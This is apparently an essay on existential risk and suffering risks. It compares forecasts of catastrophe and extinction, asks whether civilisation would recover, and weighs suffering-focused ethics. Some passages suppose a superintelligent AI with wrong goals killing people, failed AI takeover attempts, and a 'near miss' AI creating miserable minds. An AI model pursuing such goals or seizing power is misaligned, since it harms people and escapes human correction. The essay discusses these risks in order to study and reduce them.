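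The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, made a more careful attempt in 2022 with a four-month tournament on existential risk. The 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 come from a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, except the experts' totals, which come from the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

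| Cause and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogens, superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 22% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 33% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 12% |
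| Any cause, experts | 20% | 6% | 43% |

The last column uses the inequality above to give the share of the future's value that a catastrophe with survivors would have to destroy, on average, for such catastrophes to matter as much as extinction. For $P_1$ it uses the catastrophe forecast minus the extinction forecast, which is only approximate because the forecasts are medians.

For nuclear weapons and engineered germs, the threshold is between 1 and 2 per cent, so anyone who thinks a war that killed a billion people would make the long-term future even 2 per cent worse should adopt the dual focus for those dangers. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are likely and harmful enough to justify a large effort, but that it is unclear whether any of them could plausibly kill everyone.

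Beckstead thought that AI was the one area where extinction might be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe, such as the use of powerful AI to upset the balance between states. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. Muehlhauser argued that people in bunkers with stored food could survive wars and plagues, but a superintelligent machine could find and kill anyone it recognised as a threat to its goals.

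AI accounts for a larger share of the total danger in the newest forecasts. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming that AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert saw a 15 per cent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, and a 10 per cent chance of one from AI. Assuming slow AI progress, the median estimate for a catastrophe from AI was 2 per cent.

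The mean Metaculus forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent in March 2026, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The comparison is loose because different people made the two forecasts and only the panel's assumed rapid progress in AI. If the figures of 15 and 5 per cent are taken at face value, catastrophes with survivors would be only twice as likely as extinction, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent. Beckstead's first premise becomes weaker for risk as a whole as AI accounts for more of the danger, though it remains strong for wars and pandemics.

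None of these numbers is reliable. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's specialists were more pessimistic than its superforecasters, and that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI in particular.

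A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also pointed out that when the researchers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to this, but nobody had tested them. Even an effect a thousandth as strong would matter here, because it would probably distort the tiny extinction figures more than the catastrophe figures, and the thresholds in the table depend on the ratio between them.

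### Why civilisation might not get back on course

Beckstead's general reason for doubting full recovery is that nobody knows why the last few centuries went so well. Incomes and scientific knowledge grew faster than ever before. Many countries adopted democracy, abolished slavery and became more tolerant of religious and political differences. Women gained rights, and violence per person fell to the lowest level in history. Economic historians still disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and Beckstead suspected there was even less agreement about what caused the social changes.

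He asked several historians whether industrialisation had to happen. David Christian thought that some very general features of it, such as the use of fossil fuels, were almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and generations. His evidence was that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact for most of history but developed along similar lines at different speeds. Christian warned that many historians would reject this view, and Joel Mokyr did. Mokyr held that Europe industrialised because of an unusual scientific culture in which people valued experiment, questioned authority and wanted to put discoveries to use. He thought that without that culture, no country would ever have developed computers, nuclear reactors or antibiotics.

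Christian's evidence is good for farming and cities, which people invented several times. It is much weaker for industry and democracy on a modern scale, because the regions came into contact before a second one had industrialised independently. Mokyr's argument applies less well to survivors, because it explains why people might never have discovered modern technology, and survivors would already know that it works. They would still need the habits of testing and doubt to rebuild it fully or go beyond it.

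Past disasters provide little evidence about whether a lesser catastrophe could ruin the long-term future. The Black Death killed between 17 and 45 per cent of the world's people, by the estimates Beckstead cited, but it came before the period of rapid progress and so could not have interrupted it. The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed about 5 per cent or less. Progress mostly continued after them, although Beckstead noted that the Second World War could have had a worse outcome.

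He compared humanity to someone growing their first redwood from a sapling. They do not know how saplings work, so even if they know that cutting off 40 per cent of the branches will not kill the tree, they cannot be sure that it will still reach its full height. The analogy is a good reply to anyone who is certain of recovery. But it does not help us distinguish a 1 per cent chance of lasting damage from a 30 per cent chance, and if we do not know what causes progress, we also do not know how robust those causes are. The analogy may be enough for nuclear war and pandemics, where the threshold is 1 or 2 per cent, but it is not enough for AI.

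### Lost science and long delays

Beckstead also described specific ways a level 1 event could do lasting harm. One is the loss of scientific skill. Much of what good scientists know is tacit, and students learn it by working beside them rather than from books. Progress also requires inventors who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that pay for the work. Only a limited number of places are strong in all of this. If a war or plague hit those places hardest, science might stall for decades, or scientific culture might disappear.

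A long stall would leave more time for something else to go wrong. Natural disasters would add little risk if recovery took no longer than Rodriguez expected. Weapons are a more serious danger, because people can copy and use them long after losing the ability to invent new ones. If a pandemic struck a world with advanced biological weapons, the survivors would still have those weapons and might be less able to make vaccines. They might also burn the remaining fossil fuels before finding replacements, which would make it harder to industrialise again. If scientific culture never returned, humanity might never develop the technology to leave Earth.

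### Worse values and worse governments

Social progress might stop even if technology did not. Beckstead suggested that some societies strengthen openness, tolerance and equality over time, and that others might strengthen opposite values in the same way. As culture becomes more global, one set of values could more easily dominate everywhere. People with those values might later settle the stars and still achieve far less than they could have.

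A catastrophe could also shift power between states. If it hit open societies hardest, an authoritarian state might gain the kind of influence the United States had when Beckstead wrote. Such a state could hold back science or spread its own form of government, and advanced technology might make its rule permanent.

Democracy could also be lost without a catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that rapid AI progress would be followed by at least two of eight large democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040. The eight include the United States, India and Germany. Some of the forecasters expected AI to strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This makes the loss of democracy more plausible, but it also means that Beckstead cannot compare a post-catastrophe world with a future in which democracy is safe,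 because a catastrophe's long-term damage is only what it adds to existing dangers.

The damage could also spread through war between states. Beckstead thought that an extreme catastrophe might remove whatever conditions had made such wars rarer. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme. A similar programme with later technology could be far more destructive, and its targets might already be weakened by the first disaster, so a level 1 event could lead to a level 2 event.

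The last mechanism is an irrevocable mistake with a new technology. Beckstead's main example was a superintelligent AI system with the wrong goals. He thought this much more likely if less capable scientists built the system for an authoritarian regime in a violent world than if careful scientists built it in an open society. He had similar worries about genetically enhancing humans and deliberately altering the climate (geoengineering).

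These mechanisms require disasters of different severity. Science would probably collapse only after an extremely severe disaster. Distrust, an arms race or a shift of power could follow a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left most laboratories standing. This matters for the comparison with extinction because catastrophes of about that size are probably the most common and the easiest to recover from physically. If they do lasting harm, it is most likely through politics and values.

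### MacAskill on democracy after a catastrophe

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects technology to add new ways of killing billions of people, including huge numbers of drones, wholly artificial viruses and failed attempts by AI systems to take over. He thinks such catastrophes could affect the distant future by destroying existing democracies or by leaving behind a world culture that is less cooperative, trusting, impartial and morally open-minded.

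The argument about democracy relies on MacAskill's impression that the world is more democratic now than we should expect if history were rerun from an earlier point. If he is right, a catastrophe that forced humanity to start again would probably leave it with less democracy. Critics challenged both MacAskill and Beckstead on this in 2026. MacAskill says that many of his proposals will probably turn out to be mistaken.

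An invented example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose that a democratic world has a long-term future worth 1 and an authoritarian world has one worth 0.5. The chance that the world is democratic when its institutions become permanent is 60 per cent without a catastrophe and 40 per cent after one. The catastrophe then lowers the expected value of the future from 0.8 to 0.7, a loss of one eighth. That is far above the thresholds for nuclear war and pandemics but below the ones for AI. If the chance of democracy fell by only two percentage points, the loss would be 1.25 per cent, and the comparison would be close even for pandemics.

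This example depends on when institutions become permanent. If that happened a thousand years after the catastrophe, democracy would have had many chances to return. MacAskill thinks it could happen much sooner, because people could use artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can) to enforce laws and agreements indefinitely. A catastrophe just before that point would be especially dangerous, unless it also delayed the technology by centuries.

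### Could a catastrophe improve the future?

In conversations, Beckstead had heard three arguments that a level 1 event might improve humanity's prospects. He thought together they were weaker than the reasons for expecting harm, but admitted this judgement would be hard to justify formally.

The first is that a disaster might be a *warning shot* that persuades governments to prepare for something worse. Beckstead replied that people tend to learn narrow lessons. Campaigners for better defences against disease often cite the 1918 influenza, but it did little to make anyone prepare for nuclear weapons. He also argued that hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely heavy loss in exchange for better protection against one kind of threat. Nobody disputes that immediate harm, but the claim about narrow lessons matters more for the long-term question. It is plausible but based on one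 case.

Another argument, from the *ills of modernity*, is that interrupting industrial civilisation might be good because it has damaged the environment, increased inequality, destroyed traditional cultures and treated animals badly. Beckstead thought that progress had done much more good than harm, and that people could correct its faults with far less harm than a global catastrophe would cause. He was writing for people who want humanity to realise its potential, preferably by settling space. His reply will not persuade someone who gives great weight to the suffering of farmed animals, or who expects, as Tomasik does, that space settlement would increase total suffering.

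The most interesting argument is that a catastrophe might give humanity more time to prepare for dangerous technologies such as advanced AI. If it set industry back further than science and moral understanding, humanity would be more mature when it developed them. Beckstead answered that preparing decades ahead is difficult, because nobody knows what work a new technology will require or which parts of it others will leave undone. Much of the preparation becomes easier as the technology gets closer, whereas the quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever the technology is like. This is a good reason not to count extra decades alone as a large benefit. But it doesn't show that institutions would be worse after a catastrophe, and without that it doesn't show that the catastrophe would be harmful overall.

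### Three layers of defence

Weak institutions can also make extinction itself more likely, and a simple model shows how. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of protection. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops it from growing into a global one. *Resilience* keeps some people alive through a global catastrophe and allows them to recover. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so its probability of doing so is

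$$p = c \times g \times e,$$

where $c$ is the chance that prevention fails, $g$ the chance that response then fails, and $e$ the chance that resilience fails after that. Halving any one of the three halves $p$. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors therefore advise asking which probability people can most easily halve, and they conclude that a large enough budget should usually pay for all three layers.

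Most measures strengthen one layer against one danger. A telescope that finds asteroids early helps to prevent an impact, for example, and does nothing about a virus. Poor governance weakens every layer against many dangers at once. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Layer | What poor governance does | Chance of failure, good governance | Chance of failure, poor governance |
|---|---|---|---|
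| Prevention | States race or fight instead of agreeing on limits, and nobody enforces safety rules | 20% | 40% |
| Response | Officials hide bad news, and governments distrust each other too much to act together | 10% | 20% |
| Resilience | Food reserves run down, and survivors fail to share what is left | 5% | 10% |
| **All three fail** | | **0.1%** | **0.8%** |

Each layer is only twice as likely to fail, but extinction becomes eight times as likely. To bring the risk of extinction back down by strengthening a single layer, people would have to cut that layer's chance of failure to an eighth of its new level.

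Because the layers' failure rates are multiplied, it is also a mistake to average them first. If good and poor governance are equally likely, the layers fail 30, 15 and 7.5 per cent of the time on average, and multiplying those figures gives a 0.34 per cent chance of extinction. The correct figure is 0.45 per cent, the average of the 0.1 per cent risk under good governance and the 0.8 per cent risk under poor governance. The layers tend to fail together, so a forecaster who estimates each one separately and multiplies the results will underestimate the danger.

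Some evidence suggests that governance matters for the third layer. *No Place to Hide?*, a 2026 review of which regions would best withstand global catastrophes, lists good governance, meaning more democracy and less inequality, among the sources of resilience cited most often in the literature, along with isolation, self-sufficiency in food and decentralisation. Australia does well against the widest range of disasters, but even it would need trade and international cooperation. However, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that more cooperation can also make countries more dependent on one another, which gives a failure in one place more ways to spread.

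They count global catastrophes among the conditions that weaken the layers. Two disasters in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. Their smaller example is the deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two airliners on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to the one where they collided that the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off were unavailable. On a larger scale, they imagine a conventional war that turns nuclear and permanently destroys civilisation. Much later, the survivors' descendants die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

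This allows a rough estimate of one part of Beckstead's argument. Suppose humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next century with its defences intact, and a nuclear war weakens all three layers equally for that century. Each layer would have to become about 43 per cent more likely to fail for the added risk to reach the 1.9 per cent threshold for nuclear weapons. If each became only 10 per cent more likely to fail, the added risk would be a third of a percentage point, far too little on its own to reach the threshold. The model covers only extinction, so the risk of a lasting dictatorship or decline in moral concern would add to either figure.

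## The view that preventing vast suffering comes first

People who prioritize preventing extinction and people who also worry about lesser catastrophes disagree about how well survivors would recover, but most of them assume that a future with humanity in it is worth having. Researchers who work on s-risks either doubt this or think it matters less than how much suffering the future holds. They would rather make the worst futures less likely than make a long future more likely.

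DiGiovanni's 2023 guide breaks the case for prioritizing suffering risks into three premises. First, people should try to influence the long-term future, because most beings will live then and present actions can predictably help them. Second, reducing intense suffering should be among their main aims in doing so. Third, the best way to reduce it is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes, rather than to remove the last of the suffering from a typical future. People who prioritize preventing extinction usually accept the first premise and mainly dispute the other two.

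### Extinction prevention as a lottery

In their 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, each a chance at one possible future. A few tickets win a utopia that almost anyone would admire. Others win great happiness mixed with some serious suffering, and the worst win suffering on an unprecedented scale. Deflecting an asteroid buys more tickets without changing the mix of prizes.

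Let $H$ and $S$ be the happiness and suffering to expect if humanity survives, and let $w$ be the number of units of happiness a person thinks it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering. By that person's values, more tickets are worth having only if

$$\frac{H}{S} > w.$$

If the ratio on the left is 100, someone with a $w$ of 10 should buy and someone with a $w$ of 1,000 should not. Some prominent effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they put the ratio at a million, which would mean that even someone with a $w$ of 1,000 should buy. Althaus and Gloor accepted that the ratio is probably above one, perhaps well above, but thought a million was far too confident an estimate given how many possibilities nobody has thought of. They added that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous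 amounts of it, so the average future could be good even if the median one is not.

They also suspected that optimists were fooling themselves. People avoid thinking about horrors, a utopia is more inspiring to work for, and preventing extinction also protects one's own family. These are good reasons to distrust a very optimistic estimate, but they don't establish what the right estimate is. People who spend their careers imagining disasters may also be biased.

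Reducing s-risks improves the future humanity can expect if it survives, rather than making survival more likely. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* points out that this improvement is valuable whether or not anyone also wants to raise the odds of survival. Someone who puts preventing extinction first can therefore agree that the work is worthwhile and dispute only how much effort it deserves.

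Althaus and Gloor thought work on s-risks deserved more attention, partly because hardly anyone was doing it. Their own organisation was the only one they knew of with s-risks as its main focus, and in a neglected field the easiest opportunities are often still available. That argument may be a little weaker now. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says that longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future, have shifted over the past few years towards AI risks other than extinction. But those risks need not involve vast suffering, so s-risks could still be neglected.

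### Gloor on utopias, wars and pandemics

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, works out what people should do if their main long-term aim is to prevent very bad futures. He imagines two futures, each with a 10 per cent chance. In one, life on Earth goes on indefinitely as it is today. In the other, settlers spread through space and create astronomical suffering with almost no happiness. One project would turn every future of the first kind into a paradise, while a rival project would make the second kind one percentage point less likely.

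If the second future contains a billion times as much suffering as the first, the rival project prevents a hundred million times as much suffering as the paradise project. The billion is invented, but any very large number gives the same ranking. Gloor therefore thinks downside-focused people should hope for utopia but put their own effort elsewhere.

He expected most futures to mix happiness and suffering. He guessed that a near-perfect civilisation spanning many galaxies was about 40 times less likely than all the less happy results of settling space combined, and that futures of almost pure misery were also very rare. He said he would become more hopeful if, for instance, many countries outlawed factory farming within a couple of decades.

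A war or pandemic that killed everyone would also end the risk that humans spread suffering through space. But Gloor thought a large biological or nuclear catastrophe had roughly an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space settlement, and even a very long delay hardly matters on a cosmic timescale. For someone trying to reduce suffering, the value of preventing such a catastrophe therefore depends largely on whether a rebuilt civilisation would be worse than the present one.

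His two considerations fit into a short formula. Let $s$ be the expected suffering in the long-term future if the catastrophe does not happen, $s'$ the expected suffering if it happens and civilisation recovers, and $r$ the probability of recovery. If a failure to recover means no suffering on a cosmic scale, preventing the catastrophe changes the expected total from $rs'$ to $s$. That is an improvement only if

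$$\frac{s'}{s} > \frac{1}{r}.$$

The rebuilt civilisation's future would have to contain about 8 per cent more suffering than ours if the chance of recovery were 93 per cent, and 25 per cent more if it were 80 per cent. Gloor thought a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, because of its values or its arms races, but not by enough to make prevention a good use of effort. He had little confidence in that judgement and told a commenter that he mostly relied on other people's views about recovery. The thresholds are low enough that someone a little more worried about the survivors' politics could reasonably conclude the opposite.

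Gloor was somewhat more confident that measures that only make recovery more likely are harmful by downside-focused standards alone. They would raise the chance that space is settled under a civilisation that might be worse than ours. Althaus and Gloor had expressed the same worry about disaster shelters, and it would apply to Hanson's refuges. But few real measures only make recovery more likely. Developing alternative foods might speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, and one commenter argued that such foods would also make a collapse less likely.

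### Why AI is a different case

Unlike a virus, a superintelligent AI system that killed everyone would probably then settle space, because almost any goal is easier with more resources. It might cause vast suffering there. Gloor concluded that work on AI alignment could prevent both extinction and vast suffering, which makes it far more attractive to downside-focused people than work on wars or pandemics.

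Alignment work also risks a *near miss*, in which an AI system ends up with almost the right goal. Such a system would care about minds, so a small mistake in its idea of happiness could lead it to create enormous numbers of them in miserable conditions. A system with an arbitrary goal would be indifferent to suffering and create it only when that served its goal. DiGiovanni gives a harmless real example of a bug reversing a goal. OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but the bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

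Gloor judged alignment work to be neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering if researchers pay little attention to such failures, and very good if they guard against them. He recommended building AI systems that people can correct, rather than trying to write a full account of human values into early ones. DiGiovanni was more doubtful, partly because an AI system that reliably obeys people would also obey a sadist. The 2023 guide instead favours research on how AI systems with different goals could bargain without destructive conflict.

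### The moral premises that are enough

The simplest premise is that no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering. In the lottery, this makes $w$ infinite for those kinds, so any real chance of them is a decisive reason not to buy more tickets.

A weaker premise is that suffering matters more than happiness by some finite factor. Gloor estimated that a person becomes downside-focused if they think preventing extreme suffering is about 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating the best possible happiness. These numbers mean little without a specific comparison. In DiGiovanni's example, a person would accept one extra case of kidney stones in return for a thousand extra experiences of falling in love. Someone who refuses that trade is more suffering-focused. The trade that matters for the long-term future is harder to judge, because presumably nobody has felt the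 best or worst states a mind could have.

Other people hold that it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone whose life contains more happiness than suffering. Philosophers call this the *Asymmetry*. It removes most of $H$ from the lottery, since nearly all future happiness would belong to people who do not exist yet. It does not imply that suffering outweighs happiness in the lives of people who already exist, and someone who accepts it can still care a great deal about preventing extinction for the sake of everyone alive today.

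One commenter objected that Gloor's label lumps together people who agree on very little. Someone who gives suffering slightly more weight than happiness has much more in common with a classical utilitarian than with someone who thinks happiness can never compensate for suffering. Gloor replied that he was sorting views by the projects they recommend, and that on long-term questions these fall roughly into two groups. This grouping is useful for choosing between research projects but less useful for extinction, on which people in the downside-focused group can disagree completely.

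People can also put s-risks first without accepting any of these premises. A classical utilitarian might do so because the work is neglected, or because the worst outcomes are easier to prevent than the best ones are to achieve. Gloor argued that rights-based moralities also fit better with preventing s-risks than with preventing extinction, because they usually treat causing harm as worse than failing to create something good. People who are unsure which moral theory is right have a further reason to prioritize s-risks. In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel said that preventing the suffering even in his mostly happy universe seems valuable under all plausible moral views. There is much less agreement about which good things should fill the universe.

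*Axiological Cluelessness*, a 2025 preprint, argues that people may know little or nothing about whether the long-term future will be good or bad on balance. On a strong version of that claim, reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than some global health charities. This weakens the case for prioritizing extinction prevention, even if suffering gets no extra weight, but it doesn't help in deciding how to improve the long-term future.

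### Imposing a risk for someone else's benefit

Knutsson's 2025 article draws on the ethics of risk rather than starting from a sum of happiness and suffering. Philosophers in this field study when one person may expose another to danger. They find a risk harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed have not agreed to it, and if somebody else gets the benefit. A risk is harder still to justify when taken for a *pure benefit*, one that does not relieve anything bad.

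Most people would accept driving a little less carefully than usual to get a badly injured stranger to hospital, even though it puts pedestrians at slightly higher risk, because it may save the stranger from lifelong pain. Few would accept the same driving if its only purpose was to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

Knutsson argues that filling space with happy beings is like the second drive. Beings who do not exist are not missing anything, so their happiness would be a pure benefit, and they cannot consent to the risk of extreme suffering. A wonderful future and a terrible one would also contain different people, so nobody who suffered in the terrible future would have had a chance of living in the wonderful one. He concludes that people should generally prevent extinction only in ways that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe large-scale suffering. Preventing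 a great war would be one such way.

The argument leaves much of the ordinary case against extinction in place. Stopping a pandemic prevents the deaths of living people, and Knutsson counts each such death as a personal disaster. But he rejects the additional reason that Parfit and Bostrom gave, which is the value of all the lives that would come later.

The same reasoning seems to count against having children, since every child faces some risk of terrible suffering and cannot consent to it. Knutsson partly agrees, describing not creating beings as an exceptionally effective way to spare them disasters. But most people think parenthood is permissible, so they have to accept that a small enough risk of extreme harm can be worth taking for the sake of happy lives. To apply that view to humanity's future, they need to know how large the risk is.

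### How likely are s-risks?

If s-risks are extremely improbable, giving them priority may resemble Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to return an infinite sum tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly false, but any probability above zero that it is true makes the expected gain infinite. One way to avoid paying is to ignore extremely small probabilities, and a critic might ignore s-risks on the same grounds.

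The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that vast suffering could come about in many separate ways. If ten independent routes each had a 1 per cent chance of leading to it, the chance that at least one would do so is almost 10 per cent. The essay adds that all three kinds of cause in Baumann's typology have already produced enormous suffering on Earth, and that future technology and larger populations could increase its scale.

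The routes are less independent than the example suggests. Most of them require either large-scale space settlement or enormous numbers of sentient digital minds. If the chance that either happens is 20 per cent, the combined chance of the routes that depend on them cannot exceed 20 per cent, however many there are. Unplanned happiness could also arise in many separate ways, as Althaus and Gloor acknowledged in a footnote.

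DiGiovanni, who supports work on s-risks, wrote in 2023 that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, that most intelligent agents would have aims other than causing suffering, and that nobody had made a case that s-risks are highly probable. Gloor, another supporter, told a commenter that very good futures seem much more likely than very bad ones, because people will aim for the good ones. S-risks still differ from the mugger's promise, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance would be far too high to ignore. But a low probability matters a lot to someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight, and who could reasonably work on preventing extinction instead.

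### Whether anyone can act on such speculation

Even if s-risks are likely enough to matter, people may be unable to tell which actions reduce them. For example, persuading people to care about more kinds of minds might protect those minds, but it might also encourage settlers to create far more of them, some with miserable lives.

DiGiovanni's guide suggests two ways around this problem. The first is to look for forms of lock-in that could happen fairly soon, such as rule by an AI system with fixed goals. To avoid one, people need to predict the events that lead up to it, which is easier than predicting the next million years. The second is to help later generations act on knowledge we don't have, for example by promoting norms against risking immense suffering.

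Preventing the worst outcomes may also be easier than achieving the best. Althaus and Gloor thought that a utopia requires many things to go right at once, whereas whole classes of terrible outcomes could be easier to avoid. Ensuring that an AI system never develops the goal of taking power from humans, for example, may require much better methods for understanding neural networks, while making it less prone to destructive conflict might require only rough control over some of its preferences. This is plausible, but DiGiovanni left open whether s-risks are easier to reduce than other long-term risks.

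Three years later, DiGiovanni, the guide's author, made a much more radical argument. *Cluelessness* (2026) holds that impartial concern for everyone's welfare cannot justify preferring any action to any other. To justify such a preference, you would need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences would find one action better. But people understand consequences across the cosmos only very vaguely and have never thought of many of them. People trying to do the most good have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni denies that we can assume the unknown effects cancel out, because each new discovery changes what we should expect of the rest.

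*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a 2026 reply, calls this an extremely strong sceptical claim. It argues that it is far too early to conclude that careful work could never support a reasonable judgement, since a question can be very difficult without being hopeless. That is a good objection to treating the matter as closed, but it does not answer DiGiovanni's point about past reversals, which are a reason to expect more.

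If DiGiovanni is right, the impartial cases for working on s-risks and for preventing extinction both fail. Reasons that do not depend on total consequences, such as the virtue of compassion, would remain. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests working on dangers that people with many different aims want to reduce, such as sadism among the powerful. It also warns against acting too early, because making s-risks more likely could be the worst thing a person ever does. DiGiovanni would still ask why anyone should expect following these rules of thumb to make the whole future better.

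### Leaving the problem to future people

According to the argument from *option value*, perhaps we should prevent human extinction and leave later decisions to our descendants, because if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to make them. Later generations will probably be richer and know more than we do, and they will have their own reasons to prevent vast suffering. They could even decide not to settle space.

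In the guide, DiGiovanni shares some of this optimism. Health and life satisfaction have improved, and many people now care about a wider range of beings than their ancestors did. Future people may well get rid of poverty and congenital disease without our help. DiGiovanni sees this as a reason to concentrate on the worst cases, which future people might not be able to fix.

Gloor argues that the option-value argument relies on wise and compassionate people being in charge, and that such futures need the least help. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events become irreversible before such people can take control. Keeping humanity alive doesn't give later generations a choice if an AI system or a cruel ideology has already taken it away. DiGiovanni adds that settlers who left for other stars before agreeing on their values might be too far apart to coordinate later.

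Gloor still gives option value some weight, since later generations may learn things that greatly change our conclusions. But he denies that it makes preventing extinction the top priority for someone who thinks upside-focused views have only a small chance of being right. The disagreement is mostly about how likely humane people are to stay in control and how far their concern will extend. The historical evidence on the second point is mixed. Moral concern widened in other ways between 1970 and 2020, but the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion to about 70 billion.

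### Whether the view welcomes extinction

If the future will contain more suffering than its happiness can justify, an early and painless end to humanity seems desirable. The commenter who criticised Gloor's categories wrote that people who think happiness can never make up for suffering should perhaps try to blow up the world.

People who care about happiness can face a similar problem. *Longtermism, risk and extinction* discusses the conclusion that anyone sufficiently risk-averse should give money to hasten extinction rather than prevent it. A risk-averse person gives a long, miserable future more weight than its probability alone would justify.

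Gloor admits that his conclusion about extinction is counterintuitive and that many people may prefer a morality without it. But he says downside-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction. He thinks morality includes duties to cooperate with other people and respect their goals, as well as to care about suffering, and that very few people are comfortable with the thought of extinction. He also warns that nothing good would come of people sabotaging each other's work whenever they disagree about the future. Althaus and Gloor likewise urge people who work on s-risks to compromise with those who want humanity to spread through space.

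These are good reasons not to cause extinction, but they come from cooperation and respect for other people. Someone could accept all of them and still think a lifeless universe would be no loss. Knutsson comes close to this position. He thinks killing ten billion people would be worse than killing ten million because more people would die, but he does not consider an empty planet a disaster or human extinction a separate moral concern in itself.

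## Whether preventing catastrophes reduces future suffering

Gloor concluded in 2018 that preventing wars and pandemics was probably a poor use of effort for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. Brian Tomasik had been more hopeful in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He asked whether even a pure negative utilitarian, who cares only about minimising suffering, might have a reason to prevent catastrophes.

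Tomasik asked how a disaster short of extinction would affect the survivors' politics. He argued that a catastrophe disrupts societies, which makes war more likely, and that war pushes states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) as fast as they can. A race to build AGI leaves less room for compromise between people with different values, so it is more likely to lead to suffering that a more careful world would have avoided. Tomasik never thought the question was settled, and in 2015 he largely changed his mind.

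### From catastrophe to war

Tomasik offered little direct evidence that catastrophes cause wars. He listed dangers such as pandemics and nanotechnology weapons and judged that all would probably make war more likely. Research on smaller disasters mostly supports him, with some large exceptions. In *Contention, Cooperation, and Context*, Canavan and Ide (2024) reviewed two decades of studies on natural hazards and political conflict. Disasters increased the risk of conflict in 55 per cent of the studies and reduced it in 23 per cent. The evidence that disasters increase conflict was strongest for low-intensity conflicts, and the effect depended heavily on conditions such as earlier instability, inequality and the quality of government.

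Counting studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and some of the contrary results cover many countries. *Don’t Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict*, which uses worldwide data from 1950 onwards, found that countries hit by storms, floods and droughts had a lower risk of civil war.

War between states matters more for Tomasik's argument, since a local rebellion is unlikely to start a race for AGI. Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry*, studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time between their militarised disputes. They attribute this to leaders who handle a disaster badly and then turn aggressive abroad to distract people at home. They expected this most often where the rivals had serious internal strife and several enemies.

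This is the closest evidence for Tomasik's claim, but a militarised dispute can be only a threat or a show of force, and none of these disasters killed a tenth of humanity. A disaster that did might leave governments too weak to fight abroad, or give them a much stronger motive to seize food and land.

### From war to a race for AI

Tomasik argues that war affects technology by bringing public money and a willingness to take risks, and by making rivals too hostile to cooperate. His example is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States employed more than 130,000 people on the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, at a cost of about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their bombs during the Cold War. India's programme grew out of its conflict with China, Pakistan's followed its defeat by India in 1971, and Israel's came from its wars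 with its neighbours.

The list shows that states that built the bomb usually had enemies, but it omits the many states that had enemies and never built one, so it doesn't show how often having enemies leads to a bomb.

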